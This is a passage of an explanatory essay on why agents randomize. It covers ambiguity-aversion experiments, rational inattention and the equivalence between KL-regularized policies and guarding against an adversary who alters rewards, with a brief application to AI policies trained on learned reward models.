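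Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that refusing information can be a sensible trade-off for an agent that expects to abandon a good plan if it hears the news. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler argued that when the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, picking one to satisfy Savage's axioms isn't clearly more rational than admitting ambiguity.

The answer depends largely on whether the agent can commit to following the coin. If it can, the flip is a single choice with a guaranteed value of 0.5, and the charge of inconsistency is weak. Otherwise, the agent never had a guaranteed 0.5, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right that counting on it is a mistake.

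### Do people value the flip?

*Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (Dominiak and Schnedler, 2009) tested whether ambiguity-averse people like to randomize. The experiment used a coin and two urns, each holding 20 white and yellow balls. One urn had ten of each color, and the other had an unknown mix. Participants valued a series of tickets, each paying 100 units of experimental money if it won. One was a "chameleon ticket", which became a yellow ticket for the unknown urn if the coin landed heads and a white one if it landed tails.

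For each ticket, participants made 20 choices between the ticket and a sure payment that rose from 2.5 to 97.5 units. The point at which they switched to the payment showed how much they valued the ticket, to within 5 units. Dominiak and Schnedler paid out on every choice instead of picking one at random, because a random pick might have served as a hedge.

They found no positive link between ambiguity aversion and a liking for randomization. If anything, ambiguity-averse participants tended to dislike the chameleon ticket. In Saito's table of their data, 6 of the 35 ambiguity-averse participants liked the coin, 17 were neutral and 12 disliked it. In Saito's formula, these three groups have a positive, zero and negative δ, respectively. Of the 14 ambiguity-neutral participants, 12 were also neutral about the coin and 2 disliked it.

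The 5-unit steps could have hidden a slight preference for the coin. But for an agent with δ = 1 and a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the coin would raise the chance of winning by 0.2, which should be large enough to detect on this scale. Saito also cites a field experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker that found significant evidence that people like ex-ante randomization.

In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) looked for hedging in people's choices without asking them to value a coin. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and the unknown bag held two chips whose colours were not disclosed. A winning bet paid €10 with the known bag and €10.20 with the unknown one, so choosing the known bag meant accepting a smaller prize to avoid ambiguity.

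In one group, participants picked a colour and then a bag. In two others, they chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die determined which choice counted. Someone who picks the unknown bag both times has an even chance of winning €10.20 whatever the bag contains, because the die, like Raiffa's coin, is equally likely to select red or blue. In one of these two groups, the die was rolled before participants chose and the result was kept in a sealed envelope, while in the other it was rolled after the chips were drawn.

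| Group | Order of events | Participants | Always chose the known bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | Choice, draw | 84 | 50% |
| Die first | Die, choices, draw | 87 | 28.7% |
| Die last | Choices, draw, die | 87 | 25.3% |

The die cut the measured rate of ambiguity aversion by almost half. Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated the two choices as a single problem and hedged, while the rest considered each choice separately. The order made no significant difference, so those who hedged seem to have satisfied the reversal-of-order axiom. Pure guessing would also have produced rates of about 50% and 25%, but it would have made all four combinations of bags equally common, and they were not.

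The size of the payments implies a high δ for those who hedged. For someone with a range of 0.3 to 0.7, picking the unknown bag twice beats picking the known bag twice only if δ is above about 0.95. This is hard to reconcile with Dominiak and Schnedler's result, where few ambiguity-averse participants had a positive δ. The two experiments used different people and tasks, and neither measured both kinds of response in the same person. People may hedge when a set of choices lets them, but not put a higher price on a ticket with the hedge built in.

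A follow-up with 215 participants tested the idea that the flip helps only if the uncertain state is settled before it. In two groups with random selection, the experimenters filled the unknown bag after participants had drawn the envelope that decided which choice counted. As Baillon and colleagues interpret Ke and Zhang's account, the random selection should then have offered no hedge. Yet measured ambiguity aversion was 11 percentage points lower in these groups than in the two groups that made a single choice.

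The evidence for this gap is weak, with a p-value of 0.093, and pandemic restrictions ended the study before it reached its planned size. Baillon and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the ambiguity-averse participants ignored the order of events. They also compared two single-choice groups, filling the bag before the choice for one and after it for the other, and found no sign that the timing mattered. People who were flipping a coin in their heads should have been more cautious when the bag was filled after the choice.

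To remove the timing problem from their coin bet, Kuzmics and colleagues told participants that someone else would toss the coin after everyone had seen the drawn balls. This makes the coin an ex-post randomization, which is worth 0.5 to the maxmin agents of Saito, Ke and Zhang, and Akita and Nakamura, whatever their attitude to an earlier flip. These agents should prefer it to the 49% chance on white, so the participants who still bet on white don't fit these models either.

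One group of 44 people saw only the video explaining that the chance of winning would be unknown once the coin had landed. Of these, 41% took the coin bet and 41% bet on white, compared with 26% and 37% of the 54 people who saw no video. So the objection did not discourage people from taking the coin bet, at least in this small sample. The objection also applied poorly to this coin, because everyone would know the colour of the ball by the time the coin landed.

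Commitment may also have made the choice easier. Afterwards, 3% of participants who watched a video and had the coin bet available said their preferences had become less clear, compared with 17% of those who had to imagine a coin toss and act on it themselves.

### When the errors come first

The order of events is easier to establish for an AI system trained on a learned reward. Developers train one model to score outputs, then train a policy to produce outputs that score well. If the scoring model no longer changes, its errors are fixed, even though nobody knows what they are, and sampling an action from the policy cannot affect them.

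For example, suppose two answers both score 1, but one is worthless and nobody can tell which. A policy that always gives the first answer has a worst-case true reward of 0. A policy that picks either answer with equal probability has an expected true reward of 0.5, whichever answer is worthless.

With the errors already in place, the policy's worst case is minₑ Σ p(x) r_e(x), which randomizing can improve. If someone could choose the error after seeing the sampled action, the worst case would instead be:

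Σ p(x) minₑ r_e(x)

If the worst case is determined after the coin lands, the value of randomizing is a weighted average of the actions' individual worst cases. That average can't exceed the best of them, so randomizing never offers protection. This applies when an attacker sees an answer before deciding which facts to falsify, or when someone closes a road after the traveller has set off.

A program can also avoid flipping again by outputting the first answer it samples. If a later step can change the answer, for instance by rejecting it and sampling again, the guarantee depends on the probabilities of the final outputs, which may differ from those of the original policy.

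The designer still has to decide whether to judge the policy by its average over draws. A designer who cares about expected reward can count the full 0.5 in the example. But if a single worthless answer would be a disaster, it matters more that the random policy gives a worthless answer half the time, and that the chance of at least one rises with the number of answers. A deterministic policy would give a worthless answer either every time or never, depending on an error the designer cannot see.

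## Why does costly attention make choice random?

An agent that trusts its probabilities has no reason to choose by flipping a coin, but its choices can still look random if finding the best action takes effort. Economists call the theory of such agents rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in papers from 1998 and 2003. The agent could learn everything relevant to its choice, but learning takes effort, so it decides how much is worth learning and acts on what it learns.

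### A noisy signal and a definite choice

Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* applies the theory to an agent choosing from a list of actions. The agent starts with a probability for each state of the world. It then chooses a costly signal, which means deciding how likely each reading should be in each state. After seeing the reading, it updates its probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

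The signal costs λ per unit of information, measured as the average fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so learning how a fair coin landed takes log 2, or about 0.693, nats. Matějka and McKay justify this measure by noting that it is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent would need to ask.

Suppose a commuter can take a red bus or a blue bus. Each day one of them is fast and the other slow, and she thinks either is equally likely to be the fast one. The fast bus is worth 1 to her and the slow one 0. Information costs 0.5 per nat, so she can glance at the timetable cheaply or study it at greater cost:

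| Chance of taking the fast bus | Information bought (nats) | Cost | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.659 |
| 88.1% | 0.328 | 0.164 | 0.717 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 0.247 | 0.703 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.319 | 0.671 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

She does best by being right 88.1% of the time. If her accuracy is a, a small improvement raises her expected payoff by 1 per unit of accuracy and her attention cost by 0.5 log[a/(1 − a)] per unit. The two are equal when a/(1 − a) is e², or about 7.4. The cost of further improvement grows without limit as a approaches 1, so she would not choose certainty even if 0.5 were replaced by any other positive number.

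She takes whichever bus the timetable seems to favour, so her choice is random only because her reading is noisy. If the timetable seems to favour the red bus, she thinks that bus is 88.1% likely to be the fast one. An observer who knows which bus is fast, but not what she made of the timetable, sees her take the fast bus on 88.1% of days and the slow one on the rest. The same 88.1% is also the solution to a game against an adversary who can alter the payoffs, so the observer can't infer her reason from the figure alone.

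Matějka and McKay prove that no two readings of the best signal lead to the same action, because the agent would use attention to tell them apart without choosing any better. Each reading therefore works like a recommendation of one action.

### The default probabilities

Write r(x, s) for the payoff of action x in state s. The agent's probability of taking x in that state is then:

p(x|s) = p₀(x) exp(r(x, s)/λ) / Σ p₀(y) exp(r(y, s)/λ)

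In each state, this is the KL-regularized policy with β = 1/λ. The default probability p₀(x), which is how often the agent takes action x on average over all states, serves as the reference policy. The agent chooses these defaults itself, along with its signal, to maximize the average over states of λ log Σ p₀(x) exp(r(x, s)/λ).

Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, reach the same result by starting with an agent that is penalized for departing from a reference policy and asking which reference policy would serve it best. The best one is the average of the agent's policies across states. The agent's average KL divergence from this reference policy equals the information its actions carry about the state. One can find the reference policy by starting with a guess, computing the best policy in each state, using the average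 of those policies as the next guess, and repeating.

In the bus example the two defaults are equal because the commuter has no reason to favour either colour. If the red bus is instead fast on 70% of days, her best defaults are about 76% for red and 24% for blue. She then takes the fast bus on 96% of the days when it is red, but on only 70% of the days when it is blue. Overall she still takes the fast bus 88.1% of the time, and she needs only 0.246 nats of information to do so. If the red bus were fast on more than 88.1% of days, she would take it every day without looking, and her choices would not be random.

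When the agent's prior beliefs treat all the actions alike, the defaults are equal and the formula becomes the ordinary softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit. Rational inattention and the logit can predict different choices when some options are duplicates. The economist Gerard Debreu objected in 1960 to how the logit handles duplicates, and economists now illustrate his objection with a traveller who takes a bus half the time and a train half the time. If a second bus appears that differs only in colour, the logit gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the traveller takes a bus two thirds of the time. A rationally inattentive agent knows that the two buses are equally fast and treats them as one option, so it still takes the train half the time. Debreu's objection also applies to a KL-regularized policy whose reference policy is fixed and uniform.

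### Costs of control and of search

An agent may know which action is best and still find it hard to carry out. Matějka and McKay trace this version of the idea to work by Stahl and by Mattsson and Weibull on an agent that has to steady a trembling hand. Someone typing on a small phone knows which letter he wants, but his thumb may land on the next key. Suppose he hits either key with equal probability when he takes no care, the right letter is worth 1, and care costs 0.5 per nat of KL divergence from his careless typing. He then hits the right key 88.1% of the time, at the same cost of 0.164. His reference policy is his careless typing, which he did not choose. Unlike the commuter, he knows about each mistake as soon as he makes it.

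In the search model of Ortega and colleagues, the agent draws options from the reference policy one at a time until it accepts one. If it accepts an option with reward r with probability exp(β(r − r*)), where r* is the highest possible reward, its final choice follows the KL-regularized policy exactly. For example, suppose half the flats on the market are worth 1 to a tenant and the other half 0. With β = 2, she accepts every good flat and 13.5% of the bad ones. She ends up in a good flat 88.1% of the time, after viewing 1.8 flats on average.

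Ortega and colleagues simulated this kind of search over a million options. More searching gave better results, but with diminishing returns. The number of options did not affect performance as long as the proportions of good and bad ones stayed the same.

*Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) treats all such decisions as processes that spend a resource to narrow down the options. The resource might be time, energy or the number of samples an algorithm draws. Entropy is one of many ways to measure how much the options narrow.

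### What are a free coin and free precision worth?

Suppose an agent flips a coin to choose between two plans, each specifying the agent's effort and what it does afterward. Each plan is worth its expected payoff minus its cost, so by the same linearity argument as before, the coin flip cannot be worth more than the better plan.

If the timetable points to the red bus, that bus is worth 0.881 to the commuter, the blue bus 0.119, and a coin flip between them 0.5. A typist who flipped a coin to decide which key to aim for would aim at the wrong one half the time, and would still need care to hit the key he aimed for. The tenant gains nothing by flipping a coin to decide which street to search first if she thinks the streets are equally promising. A random search order can still guard against someone who has arranged the options, but that matters only to an agent that does not trust its probabilities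 about where the good ones are.

All three people would do better if precision took no effort. The commuter would always take the fast bus, and her net payoff would rise from 0.717 to 1. Of this gain, 0.119 comes from avoiding mistakes and 0.164 from saving effort. The typist would gain the same amount from a perfectly steady thumb, and the tenant would always get a good flat if she could see every flat's value without effort.

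Being able to commit to a coin flip raises the value of the maxmin agent's bet on the unknown urn from 0.3 to 0.5. But that agent would also pay to learn the colour of the ball in advance, as would an agent with costly attention. Wanting the coin is therefore a better sign of hedging than wanting more information.

### Where the mistakes fall

If two actions have equal default probabilities, the agent takes the worse one exp(−d/λ) times as often as the better one, where d is the difference in their payoffs and λ is the cost of information per nat. When λ is 0.5, the agent takes the worse action about 82% as often as the better one if their payoffs differ by 0.1, 13.5% as often if they differ by 1, and 0.25% as often if they differ by 3.

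The agent also attends more closely when more is at stake. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on its choices as halving the cost of information, so the commuter would be right 98.2% of the time if the fast bus were worth 2. In Sims's 2003 model, the agent can instead process information up to a fixed capacity at no cost, so higher stakes would not make the commuter more accurate.

These payoffs are the ones in the agent's own utility function. If the commuter does not know that her employer is about to dismiss the next person who arrives late, she still takes the slow bus on 11.9% of days. She attends less closely where she believes mistakes do little harm, which does not protect her if that belief is wrong.

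*Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2019) shows that a rationally inattentive agent may consider only some of the available options and never choose the others. Suppose the commuter could also take a train that is always worth 0.6. Before she checks the timetable, the train is better than either bus, since each bus has an expected payoff of 0.5. Yet she never takes the train, because checking the timetable and then taking a bus is worth 0.717. If the train were worth more than that, she would take it every day and never check the timetable.

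She may ignore the train even if it is sometimes the best option. Suppose the train is worth 0.5, and there is a one-in-eight chance that both buses are slow and a one-in-eight chance that both are fast. If the cost of information is unchanged, her best plan is still to look only for signs that one bus is faster than the other. When both are slow, she therefore takes a slow bus, although the train would be better.

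### Do people ration their attention this way?

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, found in simple laboratory tasks that people adjust how much attention they give. Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, confirmed that attention responds to incentives as the theory predicts. But their results do not fit a cost proportional to the fall in entropy, the cost that produces the softmax formula. They fit better with a more general cost that allows for a more flexible response to incentives and for some states to be harder to tell apart than others.

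The entropy cost is restrictive in both respects. A single number, λ, determines how accurate the agent is at every level of stakes, so a commuter who is right 88.1% of the time for a prize of 1 must be right 98.2% of the time for a prize of 2. The cost also depends only on how likely the states are, not on how similar they look. If two pictures are equally likely, telling one with 49 red dots from one with 51 has the same cost as telling one with 10 from one with 90, although the second task is much easier.

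In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show that other information costs lead to other choice rules, which include a wide family of standard models. Costly attention can therefore explain random choice even if the softmax formula mispredicts how often people make each mistake.

### People who vary their answers on purpose

Some patterns that seem to point to costly attention also occur when people mix deliberately. One is that adding an option can make people choose an existing option more often. Suppose there is a 75% chance of dry weather, and a stallholder can sell books for a sure profit of 0.5, or umbrellas for a profit of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If information costs 0.5 per nat, she sells books every day and never checks the forecast. Now suppose she can also sell ice cream, which earns 3 in dry weather and loses 3 in rain. Checking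 the forecast becomes worthwhile, and she sells umbrellas when she learns that rain is likely. The share of days on which she sells umbrellas rises from zero to about a quarter.

In most standard models of random choice, adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) proves that an agent that mixes on purpose must also violate this rule for some sets of options. If two options are attractive only as a pair, because each does well where the other does badly, adding the second makes the agent more likely to choose the first.

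Asking the same question again immediately is a better test, because a person who has just decided that one option is better, and has learned nothing since, should give the same answer. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students a series of choices between two lotteries. Each lottery paid according to the roll of a fair four-sided die, so the odds were known and there was no ambiguity. Four of the ten questions were hard because neither lottery was clearly better. In one, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, and the second paid between 32 and 56. Three questions were easy because one lottery was clearly better, though not on every roll. In the other three, one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every roll. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar, and students were paid for only one round, drawn at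 random.

In the first part, the students got the same questions several times, with others in between, and had no warning of this. In a later part, they got seven of the questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them so beforehand.

| Share of students who varied their answers | Repeats far apart | Announced repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| On at least one question | 90% | 71% |
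| On at least one hard question | 90% | 70% |
| On at least one easy question | 3% | 6% |

Costly attention can explain the first column, since a student who sees a question again after a long gap may think it through again, but it has trouble explaining the second. The first time a hard question came up in the later part, students took a median of 7 seconds to answer. They took only 2 seconds for each repeat, which is about the time needed to move the mouse. They were not thinking the question through again, yet many still changed their answer.

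Control costs could produce variation like that in the second column, because a trembling hand can err independently on every repeat, but they cannot easily explain which questions produced it. Nobody varied their answers when choosing between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103, a difference of 5 tokens. In the hard question described above, the lotteries' expected values differed by 5.5 tokens, and 45% varied their answers even when the repeats were announced. More generally, Agranov and Ortoleva found that differences in expected utility could not account for the gap between hard and easy questions.

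In the first part, the students could also pay one token, once per question, to have a computer flip a coin to choose between the lotteries. 29% of them did so at least once. Under Matějka and McKay's formula, an agent would never buy the coin, even by mistake. The exponential function is convex, so the agent always does better by dividing the coin's default probability equally between the two lotteries. Some purchases may still have been simple errors, since 4% of students bought the coin when one lottery was at least as good as the other on every roll. On hard questions, 24% bought it.

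The students' own explanations also suggest that they mixed deliberately. Of those who varied their answers to announced repeats, 79% said afterwards that they did so on purpose, and most of these mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. But the students were not paid for their questionnaire answers, and people may invent reasons after the fact.

Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their conclusion assumes people's tastes don't fluctuate from one moment to the next. If they do, even immediate repeats could produce different answers. Some students also behaved as costly attention predicts, with 23% varying their answers when the repeats were far apart but never when they came in a row. The largest group, 61%, varied their answers in both cases.

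In smaller follow-up experiments, people again chose three times in a row after an announcement. With stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students varied their answers to the hard question described above. Sixteen of 47 people varied their answers when choosing between payments at different dates, and 24 of 57 did when choosing between ways of dividing money among three people.

The odds were known, so these people were not hedging against ambiguity about probabilities. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model in which people are unsure of their own tastes. Such a person has several possible utility functions. For each one, she works out the sure amount of money that would be as good as the lottery, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. A mixture of a safe lottery and a risky one may do tolerably well under all her utility functions, even if each lottery alone does badly under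 one of them. The model resembles maxmin expected utility, but with a set of utility functions instead of a set of probability distributions.

Later experiments support the view that people randomize deliberately. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the variation in choices and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. People randomized more when the lotteries' most noticeable features favored different choices. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, also replicated the main findings and recorded mouse movements that suggested deliberate choice. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a survey by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), reports a desire to randomize both when the odds are known and when they are ambiguous, and finds that people who randomize in one setting tend to do so in others.

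## How can hedging and costly attention produce the same policy?

The KL-regularized objective subtracts a penalty from expected reward. This penalty can represent the effort of choosing precisely, as it did for the commuter who took the fast bus 88.1% of the time, or the most that an imagined adversary could take from the agent by altering the rewards. Ortega and Lee proved that the adversarial interpretation leads to the same policy. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) then worked out which alterations the adversary can make in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*.

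### The penalty as an adversary's takings

The agent first chooses its policy p. The adversary sees the probabilities and subtracts an amount c(x) from the reward of each action x. A negative c(x) is a bonus. The adversary wants to make the agent's expected loss, Σ p(x) c(x), as large as possible, subject to one constraint:

Σ p₀(x) exp(β c(x)) ≤ 1

The adversary must keep the average of exp(β × reduction), weighted by the reference policy, at or below 1. If the adversary changes nothing, the average is exactly 1. A reduction on one action raises the average, so the adversary has to add a bonus to another.

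Large reductions require disproportionately large bonuses. Suppose there are two actions, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β = 2. To take 0.1 from one action, the adversary must add 0.125 to the other, and to take 0.3, it must add 0.863. It cannot take as much as 0.347, however large the bonus.

The adversary's maximum takings are equal to the KL penalty, which one can show in three steps:

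1. The adversary uses up its whole allowance, because if the average were below 1 it could take slightly more from every action. The numbers q(x) = p₀(x) exp(β c(x)) then add up to 1, so they form a policy. Solving for the reduction gives c(x) = (1/β) log [q(x)/p₀(x)], which means that choosing the reductions amounts to choosing a policy q.
2. Substituting this into the agent's expected loss gives Σ p(x) c(x) = (1/β) [KL(p‖p₀) − KL(p‖q)].
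3. The divergence KL(p‖q) is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The adversary therefore does best by setting q = p, and it takes exactly (1/β) KL(p‖p₀).

The adversary's best move is then:

c*(x) = (1/β) log [p(x)/p₀(x)]

It lowers the reward for actions the agent chooses more often than the reference policy does, and raises the reward for actions the agent chooses less often.

This argument is an example of convex duality. The graph of a convex function is bowl-shaped and never falls below its tangents, so its height at any point equals that of the highest tangent there. The KL penalty is convex in the policy, and each q gives one of its tangents. Tangents and expected reward are both linear in the probabilities, so subtracting a tangent from expected reward is equivalent to changing the rewards.

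The agent's objective can therefore be written without a penalty:

F(p) = min over allowed c of Σ p(x) [r(x) − c(x)]

An agent that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty also maximizes its worst-case expected reward over a robust set of altered rewards r − c. A policy p earns at least F(p) under every reward function in this set. The constraint that defines the set depends on the reference policy and β but not on p, so one can compare the worst cases of different policies over the same set.

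### An example with two actions

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference policy gives both actions equal probability, and β = 2. For several policies, the table shows the rewards after the adversary's best move and the agent's resulting expected reward.

| Chance of the better action | Altered reward, better action | Altered reward, other action | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
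| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 70% | 0.832 | 0.255 | 0.659 |
| 88.1% | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 95% | 0.679 | 1.151 | 0.703 |
| 99% | 0.658 | 1.956 | 0.671 |
| 100% | 0.653 | no upper limit | 0.653 |

The KL-regularized policy chooses the better action 88.1% of the time and has the best worst case. Against this policy, the adversary lowers the better action's reward by 0.283 and raises the other's by 0.717, so both rewards become 0.717. If the agent chose the better action less often, its reward would still be higher after the adversary's changes, and the agent would regret not choosing it more. If the agent chose it more often, the other action would have the higher reward.

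An agent that always takes the better action loses nothing when the adversary adds a bonus to the other one. The adversary can therefore make that bonus arbitrarily large and bring the better action's reward arbitrarily close to 0.653. Mixing improves the worst case by 0.0635, so it protects the agent against this set of errors. If the original rewards were right, mixing would reduce the agent's reward by 0.119.

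With both rewards altered to 0.717, always taking the originally better action would earn as much as mixing. Mixing is better only because the adversary would alter the rewards differently if the policy were deterministic.

In general, the adversary's best move against the KL-regularized policy gives every action the same reward, (1/β) log Z, where Z is the sum in the denominator of the softmax formula. Ortega and Lee connect this to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. They also show that the adversary would do no worse if it had to announce the altered rewards before the agent chose a policy. In the example, it would set both rewards to 0.717, so the agent would earn that much whichever action it chose.

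Brekelmans and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps, in which the adversary can alter the reward of every action in every situation. They trained agents on a small grid where picking up a pill added 5 to the reward and stepping in water subtracted 1. On the square just before the pill, the adversary's best move was to reduce the reward for moving towards the pill and raise the reward for moving up or down towards the water. A strongly penalized agent was robust to large alterations, but its guaranteed reward was low. A weakly penalized agent acted almost deterministically and was robust only to small alterations.

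### A price instead of a limit

In Ortega and Lee's original version, the adversary may choose any reductions but incurs an exponential penalty for them. Its best choice is (1/β) log [p(x)/(β p₀(x))], which differs from the formula above by the constant (1/β) log β. This shifts every reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

Brekelmans and colleagues choose a penalty that makes this constant disappear. Their adversary incurs a penalty of (1/β) [Σ p₀(x) exp(β c(x)) − 1]. If it raises every reduction c(x) by the same small amount, the agent loses that much more under any policy, and the penalty grows by that amount times the sum. The adversary therefore gains from raising the reductions while the sum is below 1 and loses from it once the sum is above 1. It stops where the sum is exactly 1 and the penalty is zero, which is also where the constraint would have stopped it.

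### Perturbed utility

Economists have a similar result for a wider family of choice rules. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study an agent that chooses its probabilities to maximize:

Σ [p(x) u(x) − k(p(x))]

Here u is a utility function and k is a convex cost function. If k(p) = (1/β) p log p, the agent follows the ordinary softmax policy. Other cost functions lead to other policies.

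The cost may represent inattention, or the care needed to carry out a choice. But Fudenberg and colleagues show that the same formula also describes an agent that is unsure of its own utility. This agent thinks option x is worth u(x) + ε(x), and it imagines that nature picks the unknown amounts ε(x) to minimize:

Σ p(x) [u(x) + ε(x)] + Σ φ(ε(x))

The function φ is nature's cost, which rises as ε falls. Every suitable cost k has a matching φ, and vice versa. For the softmax policy, φ(ε) = (1/β) exp(−βε), and nature's best move is ε(x) = −(1/β) log p(x).

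Nature thus adds a bonus to every option, and the bonus is largest for options the agent rarely chooses. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that such an agent may want to avoid regret about the options it passed over. For instance, someone who always orders the same dish may worry that another dish was much better.

They also work out which patterns of choice fit the formula. The softmax requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to be the same in every menu that contains both. The wider family requires this only after some rescaling of the probabilities. These tests use only how often the agent chooses each option, so data that pass them fit both interpretations equally well.

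### One policy, several adversaries

A policy does not determine which adversary it protects against. If the rewards are 1 and 0, at least three penalties lead an agent to take the better action 88.1% of the time:

| Penalty | Change to the better action | Change to the other action | Both actions then pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from an even reference, β = 2 | −0.283 | +0.717 | 0.717 |
| KL from a reference that takes the better action 73.1% of the time, β = 1 | −0.186 | +0.814 | 0.814 |
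| Negative entropy, β = 2 | +0.063 | +1.063 | 1.063 |

The last row is the version with nature's bonuses. It differs from the first row only in that both altered rewards are higher by (1/β) log 2, or 0.347. This doesn't change the agent's choices, but it raises the guarantee to 1.063. No policy can earn that much under the original rewards, so they cannot be in this robust set.

For this reason, Brekelmans and colleagues advise against using plain entropy to describe what a policy is robust to. Without the reference weights, the constraint becomes Σ exp(β c(x)) ≤ 1. Two unaltered rewards already violate it, because the sum is then 2, so the policy seems to be robust only to increases in reward. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine had earlier claimed that a stronger entropy bonus can make a policy less robust, and Brekelmans and colleagues trace this claim to the same omission. When the constraint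 includes the reference policy, a stronger penalty enlarges the robust set, as one would expect.

Even together, the policy and the penalty do not determine the robust set. Brekelmans and colleagues compare their set with a smaller one from work by Derman, Geist and Mannor, which limits each action's reward separately. In the example with β = 2, the smaller set contains only rewards of at least 0.717 for both actions. Both sets have the same worst case, so they give the same penalty. But the larger set also contains the original rewards, and many others in which one action's reward is below 0.717 and the other's is above it.

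### When the adversary moves

In all these games the adversary sees the agent's probabilities but must alter the rewards before the agent draws its action. If the adversary could wait for the draw, it would add a bonus to the action not taken and reduce the reward of the chosen action by up to 0.347. The mixture would then be worth 0.881 − 0.347 = 0.534, while always taking the better action would still be worth 0.653.

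Suppose the agent is unsure about the timing and gives a probability g to the adversary moving before the draw. The reference policy is even, so the adversary takes the same 0.347 from either action if it moves afterwards. This loss does not depend on the policy. The agent therefore maximizes:

Σ p(x) r(x) − (g/β) KL(p‖p₀) − a constant

This is the original objective with the penalty multiplied by g. If β = 2 and g = 1/2, the agent follows the same policy as an agent with β = 4 that is sure the adversary moves first. Both take the better action 98.2% of the time. As g approaches zero, the policy becomes deterministic. An observer cannot tell from the agent's choices whether it fears a weak adversary or a strong one that may move too late.

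If the reference policy is uneven and the adversary moves after the draw, the adversary can take more from actions that have low probability under the reference policy. This gives the agent another reason to avoid those actions. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's probability under the original KL-regularized policy, raised to the power 1/g.

### The same choices for different reasons

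The duality shows that two objectives have the same best policy. This is weaker evidence about an agent's reasons than it may seem, because, as Ortega and Lee point out, for any policy one can construct an objective that it maximizes.

In Ortega and Lee's account of costly choice, the agent tries to maximize ordinary expected utility and runs out of resources before it finishes. It does not weigh the cost of further planning, and only to an outside observer does it seem to maximize the penalized objective. This agent has no adversary in mind. Yet Ortega and Lee conclude that agents who randomize are expressing their limits by protecting themselves against bad outcomes. Their proof supports the claim that randomizing has this protective effect, but not that protection is its purpose. The man with an unsteady thumb who hits the right key 88.1% of the time is guaranteed at least 0.717 over the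 robust set, even if he has never thought about altered rewards.

A hedging agent would stop randomizing if someone proved to it that its rewards were correct, but the typist would go on hitting the wrong key.

Choices between menus can also distinguish models that predict the same choices within every menu. Fudenberg and colleagues note that one cannot tell from choices within menus whether an agent would prefer a larger menu. Suppose a third action with reward 0 is added to the two in the example. With β = 2, an agent with an entropy bonus and an agent with a KL penalty from an even reference both take the best action 78.7% of the time. But the extra action raises the first agent's objective from 1.063 to 1.120, so that agent prefers the larger menu, and lowers the second agent's from 0.717 to 0.570, so that agent prefers the smaller one.

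This comparison reveals the form of the penalty, but the agent may be hedging against ambiguity or responding to costly attention. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore cite the experiments in which people varied their answers to questions they knew would be repeated as evidence that some random choice is deliberate.

### Doubting the odds instead of the rewards

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a theory of robustness that also uses a KL penalty, but the penalty applies to nature's probabilities instead of the agent's. The agent has a baseline distribution m₀ over states of the world and fears that it is wrong. It values action x at:

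min over m of [Σ m(s) u(x, s) + θ KL(m‖m₀)]

Nature can choose any distribution m, but incurs a penalty of θ for each nat by which m diverges from the baseline m₀. A large θ means the agent trusts the baseline. Nature's best choice is proportional to m₀(s) exp(−u(x, s)/θ), a softmax with the sign reversed, which shifts probability toward states where u(x, s) is low.

A bet on red pays 1 if it wins and has a baseline winning chance of 50%. With θ = 0.5, nature lowers that chance to 11.9% and incurs a penalty of 0.164, so the bet is worth 0.119 + 0.164 = 0.283. A bet on black is worth the same. A fair coin flip between the colours, judged as a whole, is worth 0.5, because nature can't lower its expected payoff by changing the distribution.

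This agent randomizes to hedge, but its policy is not a softmax of the rewards. In the urn example, it chooses each colour half the time. If one action is certain to give a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0, it always takes the better one, because changing the probabilities of the states affects neither reward. A KL-regularized agent with the matching β of 2 and a uniform reference policy would still take the worse one 11.9% of the time. The softmax in Hansen and Sargent's theory describes the distribution that the agent guards against, not its policy.

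One can also limit how far nature may depart from the baseline instead of penalising departures. The agent then follows the maxmin rule over all distributions within the limit. In the urn example, a limit of 0.328 nats allows any chance of red between 0.119 and 0.881. A bet on either colour is worth 0.119, and a coin flip between the two bets is worth 0.5.

### Agents with both motives

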